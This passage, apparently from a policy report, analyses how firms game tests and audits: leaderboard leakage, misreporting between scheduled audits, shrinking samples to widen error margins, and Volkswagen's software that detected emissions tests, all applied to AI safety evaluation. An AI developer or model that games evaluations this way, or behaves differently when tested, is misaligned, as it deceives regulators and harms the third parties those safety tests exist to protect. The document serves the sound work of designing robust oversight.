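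Braverman and Garg suggest making the measurement noisier instead of randomizing the rule. A regulator may want to abandon a random rule later, but it cannot recover precision that its instrument never had. In some of their examples, noise improves accuracy and leads to more equal treatment of groups that differ in how easily they can game the test. A test built from a small random draw of tasks is noisy in a similar way, so its noise may have some benefit.

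### Leaks through scores

Scores can reveal information about a test even if its questions stay secret. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine-learning competitions in which participants repeatedly submit entries to the same hidden test. A participant who tries many slightly different versions and builds on whichever scores best will gradually fit the quirks of the hidden questions. On a standard leaderboard, the possible error in the scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 10,000 submissions allow ten times as much error as 100.

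Their method, the Ladder, shows a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is one point and a developer whose best score is 60 submits a version that scores 60.4, the developer still sees 60 and learns little from a gain that may have been luck. The Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows far more slowly as submissions increase, rising by only about 26 per cent between 100 submissions and 10,000.

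Participants with several accounts can get round some of this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. A regulator that knows which company made each submission can prevent this more easily than an online competition can, although companies might still share results. The Ladder also protects only the particular questions in a test, so a developer that has worked out which subjects the regulator covers can still neglect the rest.

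### Adding each model's failures to the test

Some researchers renew a benchmark by adding cases that the latest model gets wrong to a pool available for training the next model. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, show that progress under this method can stall even when nobody games the benchmark. They assume that developers can always train a model to within some small error rate on the current pool, and that the starting pool resembles the cases that matter. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three models has an error rate on the order of the square of that small rate. If the small rate is 5 per cent, its square is 0.25 per cent. Further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error any more.

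But models can forget. If a pool consists of 20 equal batches of past failures, a model that gets 5 per cent of the pool wrong might be failing an entire batch that an earlier model had learned to handle.

When people disagree about the right answers, those who search for a model's mistakes also pick up mislabelled cases, which over time crowd out representative ones. Safety tests are likely to have this problem, since raters often disagree about whether a borderline request is dangerous. Shirali and colleagues also analyse a layered design, which runs several of these processes and combines their models. It reduces the error to the order of the cube of the original rate but is much harder to organise.

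Truong and colleagues recommend that an evaluator compare its test with everything that matters and add weight where the test falls short, whether or not the last model failed there. A regulator that only adds the latest failures to its test is not following this recommendation.

### The case against secrecy

A company that fails on an unlucky draw could fairly object that a rival with an equally safe model passed. Braverman and Garg acknowledge that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features, and the Sixth Circuit demanded identical results under identical conditions when it rejected the crash-test dummy. A regulator could partly answer this objection by using the same secret draw for every model in a round, but it would have to test all the models before revealing anything, or developers tested later would learn from those tested earlier.

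Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test is any good. Truong and colleagues concede that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability, and they offer no solution. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for being open about procedure without revealing questions still in use. For example, a regulator might publish how it writes, samples and scores its questions, and release the questions once it has retired them.

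Being open about how a test is run might still not reveal that it measures the wrong thing. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 13 benchmarks and compared public benchmarks with private ones. When language models played the developers, keeping benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten benchmarks but widened it on three.

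The private versions weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. The private version of a clinical reasoning benchmark that mainly tested knowledge gave more credit for general reasoning. The simulated developers were better at general reasoning, so their scores rose without users being any better served. When the private versions kept the public weights, the gap between scores and benefit to users did not widen consistently on any benchmark. Dave and colleagues set the weights themselves and did not test whether real hidden tests weight skills differently from public ones. If one did, outsiders would struggle to notice without seeing the questions.

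Leaks can also favour some companies over others. If the regulator draws 20 tasks for each model and shows them only to its developer, a company that has submitted nine models has seen 180 tasks, and a newcomer with one model has seen 20. By the formula for the repeated game with 400 tasks, these observations make up 31 per cent of the evidence behind the first company's beliefs and 5 per cent of the newcomer's. Revealing every draw to everyone would remove this advantage, but all developers would then learn the test faster. Faster renewal helps with both problems because it makes old observations less useful.

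In some settings, a decision-maker does better by revealing its rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, as university applicants might rely on previous years' cutoffs. Some change their features in ways that don't help them under the current rule, which misleads the decision-maker about who they are. If each older rule counts for 80 per cent as much as the one after it, the decision-maker can make five times as many mistakes in the worst case as it would if it revealed the rule. This worst-case bound can be higher still when people with many different starting features can end up looking the same.

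Those are worst cases for decision-makers that never randomise, and they arise only when the hidden rule keeps changing. If it stayed the same, decision-makers could learn it from past versions. If a regulator keeps its test secret and revises it often, developers may therefore prepare for last year's version. The regulator could prevent this by announcing which subjects the test covers and keeping only the questions secret, but developers would then have no reason to work on any subject the test left out.

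## Simulations and field experiments

Keeping test questions secret does not help much if developers report their own results. Regulators often rely on figures that firms report about their own products, and check only some of them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate twelve rounds of this arrangement. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report twice a year. At that pace, twelve rounds would take six years.

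### Two ways to escape an audit

The simulated system has a true value between 0 and 1 that drifts a little each round. It could be the share of dangerous requests that an AI model refuses. The firm reports a value, p, and the number of cases behind it, n. If the auditor checks that round, it learns the true value. A sample can be wrong by luck, so the auditor objects only when the report differs from the truth by more than this margin:

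1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An honest firm reporting from a random sample would exceed the margin about 5 per cent of the time.

One way for the firm to avoid detection is to misreport only in rounds that aren't audited. If it knows that the auditor checks every third round, it can report truthfully in the four audited rounds and add 0.05 to its result in the other eight.

A developer can also escape detection by reporting on fewer cases, even if the auditor checks every round. Suppose a model refuses 50 per cent of dangerous requests and its developer reports 55 per cent. The auditor would object if the report were based on 1,000 requests, where the margin is 3.1 percentage points, but with 100 requests the margin is 9.8 points and the auditor has to accept that the difference could be luck. The smaller report is weaker evidence, and it does not cover the other 900 requests.

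Burnat and Davidson give the firm five reporting strategies:

- It adds 0.05 to every report.
- It adds 0.05 only in rounds without an audit.
- It adds 0.05 and cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 whenever the true value is below 0.40.
- It works out five plausible versions of the metric and reports the highest.
- It reports the value from two rounds earlier.

They test each strategy against five audit policies. For the first three strategies, the table gives the number of rounds before the auditor catches the firm, averaged across 30 runs.

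| Audit policy | Always adds 0.05 | Adds 0.05 between audits | Adds 0.05 and shrinks the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum of 500 cases | 2.0 | Never | 2.0 |
| Two audits, then every round once a gap exceeds 0.04 | 4.0 | Never | Never |

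The auditor rejects any report with fewer than 500 cases, so the firm cannot use a small sample to hide an overstatement. With 500 cases the margin of error is 0.044, so an overstatement of 0.05 would exceed it. But the auditor would also reject an honest report from a firm that had only 100 users.

Escalation cuts the number of rounds in which a constant overstatement goes unchecked from eight, under audits every third round, to four, because the auditor finds it at the first audit and then checks every later round. With the shrunken sample, the auditor returns repeatedly under escalation, but the gap lies inside the wider margin each time. Escalation never starts if a firm misreports only between scheduled audits, so the firm can misreport in ten rounds out of twelve.

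Only a private schedule catches a firm that is honest just when it expects an audit. When the auditor secretly drew four rounds at random, it took an average of 1.3 rounds to catch a firm that always added 0.05, and 2.1 rounds to catch a firm that was honest only in the rounds it guessed would be audited. It caught both firms in all 30 runs. A firm that picks four honest rounds at random has a 1 in 495 chance of covering all four audits. However, the margin for a small sample is just as wide in a surprise audit as in an announced one, so an auditor would need both a private schedule and a minimum sample size.

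More audits also mean more false alarms. An honest firm with 1,000 cases had about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each audit, but a 17 to 20 per cent chance of at least one over four audits. Widening the margin reduced that chance to 6.5 per cent or less. However, with the wider margin, audits every third round took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to discover the firm that reports the best of five versions.

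Burnat and Davidson wrote each strategy in advance and gave the firm no costs, profits or penalties, so their results show which audit policy catches which behaviour, but not which behaviour a firm would choose. They also chose the 0.05 overstatement and the tenfold cut in the sample so that the second escape would work. The auditor would catch an overstatement of 0.11 even with 100 cases.

### Firms that learn where the line is

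In He (2026), *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, each simulation run has 80 firms and lasts 240 periods. In every period, a firm picks one of seven strategies, which range from doing more than the law requires to breaking it openly. The cheaper strategies generally do more hidden harm. Firms learn by trial and error to prefer the strategies that have earned them most, and they copy profitable rivals. Customers respond to price, quality, reputation and perceived risk.

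The law limits how risky a firm's conduct may be, and the limit starts at 0.58. A firm counts as just inside the limit if its risk is no more than 0.045 below it. The main comparison is between a vague rule and a machine-readable one, which software can check. The results are averages over the last 30 per cent of each of 30 runs. Harm is on an arbitrary scale.

| Regulation | Share just inside the line | Share that appears just inside it | Harm |
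|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable rule, never updated | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable rule, routinely updated | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable rule with random audit margins and an outcome check | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 |

The machine-readable rule raised the share of firms just inside the compliance threshold by 4.4 percentage points. The regulator's own readings overstated the rise at 12.2 points, because readings under the vague rule were too noisy to identify many of the firms that were already there. A regulator that adopts a more precise test could likewise mistake better measurement for worse behaviour.

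Under routine updating, the regulator adjusted the limit and the audit rate when harm or clustering rose. This cut harm from 0.202 to 0.194. In matched runs, the share of firms just inside the limit fell by only 0.002, which is within the random variation between runs. Many firms moved with the limit. A regulator that learned by trial and error reduced harm further, to 0.183, but the simulation's measure of rule changes rose to 3.1, compared with 0.24 under routine updating. Real firms would find it hard to plan around a rule that changed so much.

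The last design in the table adds random audit margins and an outcome check to routine updating. The random margins make it harder for a firm to know how close to the line it can safely go. Under the outcome check, the regulator intervenes based on a noisy and partly delayed measure of harm. Compared with the machine-readable rule that the regulator never updated, this design reduced the share just inside the line by 0.032 and harm by 0.025, without raising the expected number of audits.

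A further set of 12 runs removed one part at a time:

| Design | Share just inside the line | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.383 | 0.177 |
| Without random margins | 0.389 | 0.179 |
| Without the outcome check | 0.397 | 0.197 |
| More audits only | 0.408 | 0.196 |

The outcome check accounted for most of the reduction in harm. Removing it raised harm by 0.020, while removing the random margins raised it by 0.002. Raising the chance of an audit from 12 to 16 per cent did not make up for the loss of either. This is a problem for AI regulators, because an outcome check depends on knowing how much harm occurs in ordinary use, and they know little about that.

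Even the best of these designs led to slightly more harm than the vague rule. The model partly assumes this result, so it doesn't show that vague rules are safer. In He's model, making a rule more machine-readable also makes firms adjust faster, copy each other more and do more harm through loopholes. When only the precision of the readings improved, the share just inside the line was 0.376, compared with 0.413 when everything changed at once.

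The reduction in clustering also depends on how wide a band counts as "just inside" the line. If the band is 0.08 wide instead of 0.045, the random margins and outcome check no longer reduce the share of firms in it. Even with high penalties, the simulated firms chose open violation 48.5 per cent of the time under the fixed machine-readable rule, which seems unlikely in a market with a few well-known AI developers. The simulation shows that these assumptions are enough to produce clustering at the line, but it does not estimate how any real firm behaves.

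### Measuring what gaming costs

Both simulations leave open how readily real people would game a rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in Nairobi with 1,557 adult smartphone owners. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery charging. The researchers modelled the app on lending apps that use such data to set loan sizes. They could not legally make loans, so they paid participants according to a formula instead.

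The first stage lasted 19 weeks. Each week the researchers randomly assigned participants either to a control group, whose pay did not depend on phone use, or to a reward for one behaviour. One offer was 12 Kenyan shillings, about 12 US cents, for every incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how difficult each behaviour was to change.

In the model behind these estimates, the number of extra actions equals the payment per action divided by a cost coefficient. The coefficient was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so at one cent per action, a typical participant would send about 29 extra texts but make only about two extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, so no single correction would suit everyone.

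In the eight-week second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly varied the characteristic that the app tried to guess, the formula, and whether participants could see the formula. Those who could see it also had a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn them.

The standard formula best fit behaviour in the control weeks. The adjusted formula allowed for the gaming that the researchers expected based on the first stage. To predict income, the standard formula added 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The adjusted formula kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.54 cents, but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It replaced the amount for texts received with a deduction of 0.12 cents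 for each text sent or received in the evening.

### What it cost to publish the formula

The researchers compared what each person received with what the formula should have paid, given that person's real characteristics. The table shows the typical error in dollars across all the characteristics, with extra weight on large errors.

| | Standard formula | Adjusted formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
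| Reward offered, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The adjusted formula did slightly worse than the standard one when people had no reason to game it, and 11 per cent better when they could see the formula. That improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), based on about 1,250 weekly results for the standard formula and 1,300 for the adjusted one. For income alone, the improvement was 5 per cent and could easily have been due to chance.

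Publishing the standard formula raised its error by 23 per cent. Switching to the adjusted formula on publication limited the increase to 9.3 per cent. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the 2020 version of the study, reported the second figure as about 8 per cent. A regulator legally required to publish its test could therefore avoid more than half of the loss of accuracy by designing the test on the assumption that people will read it.

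The benefit might be smaller in other cases because Björkegren and colleagues favoured characteristics for which the two formulas differed enough to compare. As they explain in a 2026 appendix, these tend to be the characteristics most open to gaming. A calculation error also affected some of the adjusted formulas, but by the final model's estimate, the median formula they used still delivered 90 per cent of the improvement that the best one would have.

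People gamed the standard formula much less than the model had predicted. The model predicted an error of $7.78 once the formula was published, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the adjusted formula was much closer, at $4.02 against an actual error of $4.13. The adjustment therefore reduced the error by 51 cents instead of the predicted $3.76. This supports the warning from Jagadeesan and colleagues that a regulator who assumes perfect gaming may set too strict a rule.

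Hiding the formula worked well, mainly because participants were bad at guessing what it rewarded. Among those who knew only the characteristic, 38.5 per cent of the estimated effects were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent among those who saw the formula. An AI developer with private tests and staff who have worked on many benchmarks would probably guess better.

The method would also be hard to copy in AI regulation. It needs many participants who can face different rules at the same time, and a regulator with six developers cannot learn much by assigning each a different pass mark. Asking experts is one alternative. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 specialists, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. A formula built on those answers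 would still have achieved about four-fifths of the predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

Sending fewer texts does not make anyone richer, so every change participants made in this experiment was gaming. The results therefore do not show how people divide their effort between gaming and improvement.

### Retraining on gamed data

Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated revision using the costs they had measured in the Kenyan experiment, which did not test it in the field. After about four rounds of refitting to the latest behaviour, the formula was nearly as accurate as the adjusted formula. Further refitting made it slightly less accurate for income. For intelligence, it eventually became less accurate than if nobody had revised it.

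In an artificial example where gaming was easier, the first formula had an average squared error of 4,198 once people responded to it. The next three had errors of 1,491, 4,215 and 1,488, and the formulas were still alternating after 1,000 rounds. A formula that anticipated the gaming had an error of 6.9.

Each of those early formulas closely fitted the previous round's data, with errors between 0.25 and 1.9, so a regulator that judged new tests by how well they explained last year's results would have approved them all.

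### When firms choose their own auditors

The Kenyan participants could change how they used their phones but not what the app recorded. A factory that pays the person taking its readings may be able to influence the record itself. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. Their two-year experiment changed the audit market to give auditors an incentive to report accurately, and compared the results with those of the existing system.

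Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Only a second measurement, such as a road test for cars, can show that reported emissions clustered just below the limit when actual emissions did not.

Duflo and colleagues found that the reform greatly reduced the share of plants that auditors falsely reported as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the reform made gaming harder, and firms improved instead. The experiment is better evidence for that mechanism than either simulation because it involved real factories and real pollution.

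It also suggests that a regulator should check who produces its numbers before it tightens a limit. Under the old system, a stricter limit might only have led auditors to report lower figures. An AI developer that selects and pays its own evaluator creates a similar conflict of interest, and giving the evaluator a reason to be accurate might achieve more than raising the required score.

However, AI regulators would find the reform harder to carry out. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure a plant's emissions, but a second evaluator of an AI model may have to rely on the same imperfect test as the first. In that case, an honest evaluator would stop a developer from misreporting its score, but not from training the model to the test. Two years also gave plants and auditors little time to find new ways around the reform. The experiment changed the auditors' incentives and did not repeatedly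 revise the pollution limit.

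## Field record: vehicle emissions testing

The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, but European regulators and carmakers have been responding to each other over carbon dioxide (CO2) since the 2000s. Laboratories measure a car's emissions in grams of CO2 per kilometre while it drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The EU adopted binding targets in 2009. Each carmaker must keep the average for its new cars below a limit, and one that misses now pays €95 for each gram over the limit, multiplied by the number of cars it registered that year. A company that sells a million cars and misses by one gram owes €95 million, so even a small change in a test result is worth a lot of money.

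Burning a litre of petrol releases about the same amount of CO2 in any car, so anyone who knows how much fuel a car uses on the road can calculate how much CO2 it emits there. This makes the test–field gap unusually easy to measure. A gap of 10 per cent means cars emit 10 per cent more CO2 on the road than in the official test.

### The old test and the first targets

Until 2017, official figures came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a gentle laboratory drive of about 20 minutes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, tracked the gap between these figures and real-world values for years. Its report *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) combined 14 data sources covering about 1.1 million vehicles in eight countries, and found that the gap grew from about 9 per cent for cars of 2001 to 42 per cent for those of 2016. For the same years, Díaz, Tietge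 and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, used data from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their fuel use, and found a gap of 4 per cent in 2001 and about 37 per cent in 2016. The levels differ because the samples differ, but both series rise by about 33 percentage points.

Official emissions fell faster once the EU had set targets. According to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising*, they fell by 1 per cent a year until 2007 and by 3 per cent a year from 2008 to 2017. They went from 170 grams in 2001 to 119 in 2017, but the gap between official and real-world emissions grew, so only about a third of the reduction (17 of 51 grams) was achieved on the road. The invented firm that splits its effort 1:3 between improvement and gaming does slightly worse, as a quarter of its gain is real.

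Much of the rest came from flexibility in the test rules. A carmaker could submit a light version of the car without optional extras, fit tyres with low rolling resistance and start with a full battery, so the engine burned no fuel recharging it. It could also declare its own figure, provided the laboratory's measurement was no more than 4 per cent higher. A car that measured 104 grams could therefore have an official rating of 100. *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, from the British vehicle-rental trade body BVRLA, reports that declared values under this test were typically about 4 per cent below the measured ones.

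Some of the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions had other causes. The test left the air conditioning off, and the car spent a lot of it standing still, so a system that stops the engine at traffic lights saved more fuel in the laboratory than on a motorway. Fitting such a system is partly improvement and partly gaming. But driving habits cannot explain most of the gap, because it shrank abruptly when the EU changed the test. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (2024) found a gap of 32.7 per cent for cars approved under the old test in 2018 and 7.7 per cent for cars approved under the new one that year.

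### Who gained and who lost

*Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation* (Reynaert, 2021) used sales data from 1998 to 2011 to study how carmakers responded to an emissions standard that took full effect in 2015. The standard was meant to cut emissions by 18 per cent. Rated emissions had already fallen by 14 per cent in the period studied, so firms had begun to adapt years before they had to comply. They did so through a combination of new technology and gaming of the test, rather than by selling more small cars or making their existing models smaller.

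Reynaert concludes that the standard missed its emission target and did not make society better off overall. Reynaert also estimates what would have happened with a more accurate test. Carmakers would have had to fit more expensive technology instead of gaming the test, so prices would have risen further and both buyers and firms would have lost more. But according to Reynaert, the extra reductions in CO2 and other harms would have been large enough to make the policy worthwhile.

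*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) finds that buyers gained on balance from carmakers' gaming, even though they paid for more fuel than the official figure led them to expect. Gaming costs a carmaker less than real compliance, and competition passes much of the saving on through lower prices. False ratings also lead some buyers to choose the wrong car, but in simulations covering a wide range of assumptions, that loss was much smaller than the effect on prices. Reynaert and Sallee describe it in a summary of the work as an order of magnitude smaller.

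When a carmaker games an emissions test, the extra pollution harms people who had no part in the car's sale. AI safety rules often protect third parties too, such as the victims of a fraud that someone planned using a model. Customer satisfaction would therefore be poor evidence that developers are not gaming a safety test.

Reynaert and Sallee also estimate that a policy of this kind roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when all the others are honest. A better fuel rating helps to sell cars even without a standard, and under a standard it also saves the firm from fitting costly technology. Competition discourages firms from holding back, as in the labour-market experiment on the ratchet effect, but here it encourages them to game.

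### Engines that behaved differently in the test

Preparing a car for the test makes the test unrepresentative. Electronic engine controls also made it possible for the engine itself to work differently in the laboratory and on the road. In 1998 the US government reached settlements with seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, over about 1.3 million engines. The official test consisted mostly of changing speeds. During steady motorway driving, the engines' software switched to a setting that saved fuel but produced far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The companies agreed to pay about $83 million in penalties, meet future limits early and pass further tests covering a wider range of driving.

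The software in these trucks only had to respond to a kind of driving that the test left out. Volkswagen's software went further and detected when a diesel car was being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, it used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the car sits on rollers and follows a known pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the wheel. When the signals matched a test, the software turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, nitrogen oxide emissions reached up to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

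Repeating the laboratory test could not have revealed the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found limited improvement. Volkswagen admitted to the deception in September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation. The regulators had at first treated the road results as evidence of a defect that the company could be trusted to repair, which delayed them by more than a year.

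A polluter can also tell from the calendar when it will be tested. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air-quality monitors run only once every six days, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used daily satellite readings and found that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days. The cuts were largest when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the standard.

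Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. They had a reason to want good readings, because a city that breaks the standard faces consequences. The counties with the largest differences tended to have wood-product manufacturing and mining, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a firm that knew the audit dates could misreport in every unaudited round without being caught. Zou found a similar response in a real programme, although the monitored areas changed how much they polluted rather than what they reported.

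### A new laboratory test and checks on the road

The EU began replacing its old test with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) in September 2017. According to The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024), the new test was partly a reaction to the Volkswagen scandal and was meant to close many of the old loopholes. It is longer and faster, and it accounts for optional extras. It applied to all new cars from September 2018, and the last cars approved under the old test went on sale in 2019.

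In the same period the EU introduced on-road tests for nitrogen oxides and fine particles, using portable equipment like that of the West Virginia researchers. Software that recognises a laboratory test does not help a car pass these tests. To phase in the requirement, the EU at first allowed new models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, so a car with a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could emit 168. The figure used for the CO2 targets still comes entirely from laboratory tests.

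For CO2, the EU uses data recorded by the cars themselves. All new cars registered since 2021 must have a device that records total fuel used and distance driven. Manufacturers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car comes in for repair. Since 2023, national authorities have also collected them at inspections if the owner agrees. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset covers about 9 million cars and 900,000 vans registered between 2021 and 2024. National authorities must also test vehicles already in use to verify their official CO2 values.

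The table brings together the main measurements of the gap for cars other than plug-in hybrids.

| Year of registration | Official test | Real-world data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2016 | NEDC | 14 sources in eight countries (ICCT, 2017) | 9% rising to 42% |
| 2001 to 2016 | NEDC | German drivers' records (Díaz and colleagues) | 4% rising to 37% |
| 2018 to 2022 | WLTP | German drivers' records (ICCT, 2024) | 8% rising to 14% |
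| 2021 to 2023 | WLTP | German drivers' records (Díaz and colleagues) | About 11–12%, rising slightly |
| 2021 to 2023 | WLTP | On-board devices (Díaz and colleagues) | 18% rising to 19% |

Figures from different rows do not form a single series. The two analyses of drivers' records under the new test both cover 2022 but differ by two or three percentage points for that year. Drivers who log their fuel mostly own their cars, so the records leave out company cars and probably understate the gap. The on-board data cover 42 per cent of the relevant cars registered in 2021 but only 13 per cent of those registered in 2023. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that the European Commission's first analysis found gaps of 23.7 per cent for petrol cars and 18.1 per cent for diesels registered in 2021. With more data on cars from the same year,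 Díaz and colleagues found a gap of about 18 per cent for both.

The new test was clearly more accurate than the old one, and the gap has grown much more slowly since. But drivers' records seem to show it widening rapidly between 2018 and 2022. Part of that rise occurred because carmakers had a reason to make their results look worse in 2018, so it is weaker evidence that they quickly learned to game the new test as well.

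### The inflated baseline

In 2017 the Commission proposed new targets for 2025 and 2030, set at 15 and 30 per cent below the level that carmakers would record in 2021. It used percentages rather than grams because nobody yet knew what typical results would be under the new test. A higher result in 2021 would therefore make both later targets easier to meet. *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, from the German research institute Oeko-Institut, describes this as a huge incentive that the Commission had created by accident.

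In 2018 the European Commission found signs that carmakers were inflating their results in the new emissions test, WLTP. Its Joint Research Centre examined 114 sets of test data and found that the emissions carmakers declared were on average 4.5 per cent higher than those measured. Under the old test, they had usually declared less than was measured. There was also some evidence that they had prepared cars to do badly. The Commission set out its concerns in a letter and a paper. Transport & Environment, a campaign group that wants stricter limits, made the concerns public in *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests*. The methods it lists include changing when the car shifted gear and starting with a depleted battery, whereas starting with a charged battery had lowered results in the old test. The manufacturers denied any manipulation.

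T&E's *Documents reveal* describes a car that would emit 100 grams in a proper test. Preparing the car badly for the test adds 5 per cent, and declaring a higher figure than the one measured adds another 4.5 per cent, which brings the official figure to about 110. A 15 per cent cut from 110 gives a target of 93.5 grams. If the carmaker then tests the car properly, it needs a real reduction of only 6.5 per cent. The 30 per cent target for 2030 would require a real reduction of 23 per cent.

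Inflated official figures are closer to real emissions, so the inflation also made the gap recorded in 2018 smaller. If declared values in the ICCT's sample were 4.5 per cent too high, a gap of 7.7 per cent would have been about 12.5 per cent against the measured values. That is close to the later figures, so much of the apparent deterioration could come from carmakers no longer inflating their results. This is only a rough correction, because the 114 sets of data were not a sample of the cars in the ICCT study. But in *On the way to “real-world” CO2 values* (2020), the ICCT expected the gap to change for cars approved from 2019 onwards, because the Commission had revised the procedure in December 2018 and the final law contained further provisions to close the loophole.

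Baseline inflation fits the ratchet effect closely in one respect, because firms made a current result look worse to get an easier target later. A firm that holds back normally gives up something now, but European carmakers avoided most of this loss because two tests were running at once. The targets for 2020 and 2021 still depended on the old test, so a company could aim for a low result on the old test and a high result on the new one. T&E argued in April 2018 that carmakers could do both within the letter of the rules. They also made only their test results worse, since the cars they sold were no less efficient.

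T&E (2018) argued that such a general pattern was extremely unlikely without collusion, because many countries tax cars by their CO2 emissions and a company that declared more than its rivals would lose sales. The theory of the ratchet effect offers some support for this, since one carmaker has only a small influence on an industry-wide baseline and would gain little by inflating its results alone. But the rules also gave each company its own reason to inflate them. The EU converted each carmaker's 2021 target into the new test's terms by using the ratio between its average results in the two tests. A company that exactly met a target of 95 under the old test would get a new target of 114 if it averaged 114 under the new test, and 120 if it averaged 120. Every company could have discovered this independently, so the pattern is not good evidence of an agreement.

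### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed electric share

A plug-in hybrid has both a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and a petrol or diesel engine. Its official emissions depend on how much of its driving the regulator assumes is electric, a share known as the utility factor. The official figure is:

utility factor × emissions in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × emissions in engine mode

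Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 150 grams per kilometre in engine mode. With a utility factor of 80 per cent, meaning that 80 per cent of the distance is assumed to be driven on electricity, its official figure is 30 grams per kilometre. If its owner drives only 30 per cent of the distance on electricity, the car emits 105 grams per kilometre, even if every laboratory measurement is correct.

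The EU's assumptions about how much plug-in hybrids drive on electricity were far too optimistic. Oeko-Institut's *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2025) puts the real share at 27 to 31 per cent. Using data from on-board devices, Díaz and colleagues calculated an average gap of 265 per cent for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021, 323 per cent for 2022 and 401 per cent for 2023. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports real emissions of 145 grams for 2024 against an official 24, based on 220,000 cars. The figures for 2023 were 138 and 28, so official emissions fell by about 15 per cent while real emissions rose by 5 per cent.

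Plug-in hybrids lower a carmaker's official emissions far more than they lower emissions on the road. Conventional cars in the same data emitted 169 grams on the road, so replacing one with a plug-in hybrid saved 24 grams. If conventional cars' road emissions were still 19 per cent above their official figure, that figure was about 142 grams and the official saving was about 118 grams, of which only about a fifth was real. Carmakers do not decide how often owners charge their cars, but they decide how many plug-in hybrids to build and sell, and they have known for years that the official figures understate these cars' emissions.

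The Commission planned to lower the utility factor in two steps. T&E dates the first step to 2025 for new models and 2026 for existing ones, and the second to 2027 and 2028. The latest road data cover cars registered in 2024, so they cannot yet show the effect of the first step. Peter Mock, who runs the ICCT in Europe, told New Mobility News (2026) that the change would still not produce accurate estimates, and that newer models were emitting more on the road.

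Carmakers then campaigned against the second step. Popa (2026), in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, reports that the European carmakers' association wanted it cancelled, and that an engine-making venture of Renault and Geely had published a paper on the harm the step would do to the industry. The Commission said in June 2026 that the change would take effect on 29 November. On 28 November, it proposed postponing the change until 2030 for cars that can travel at least 80 kilometres on electricity.

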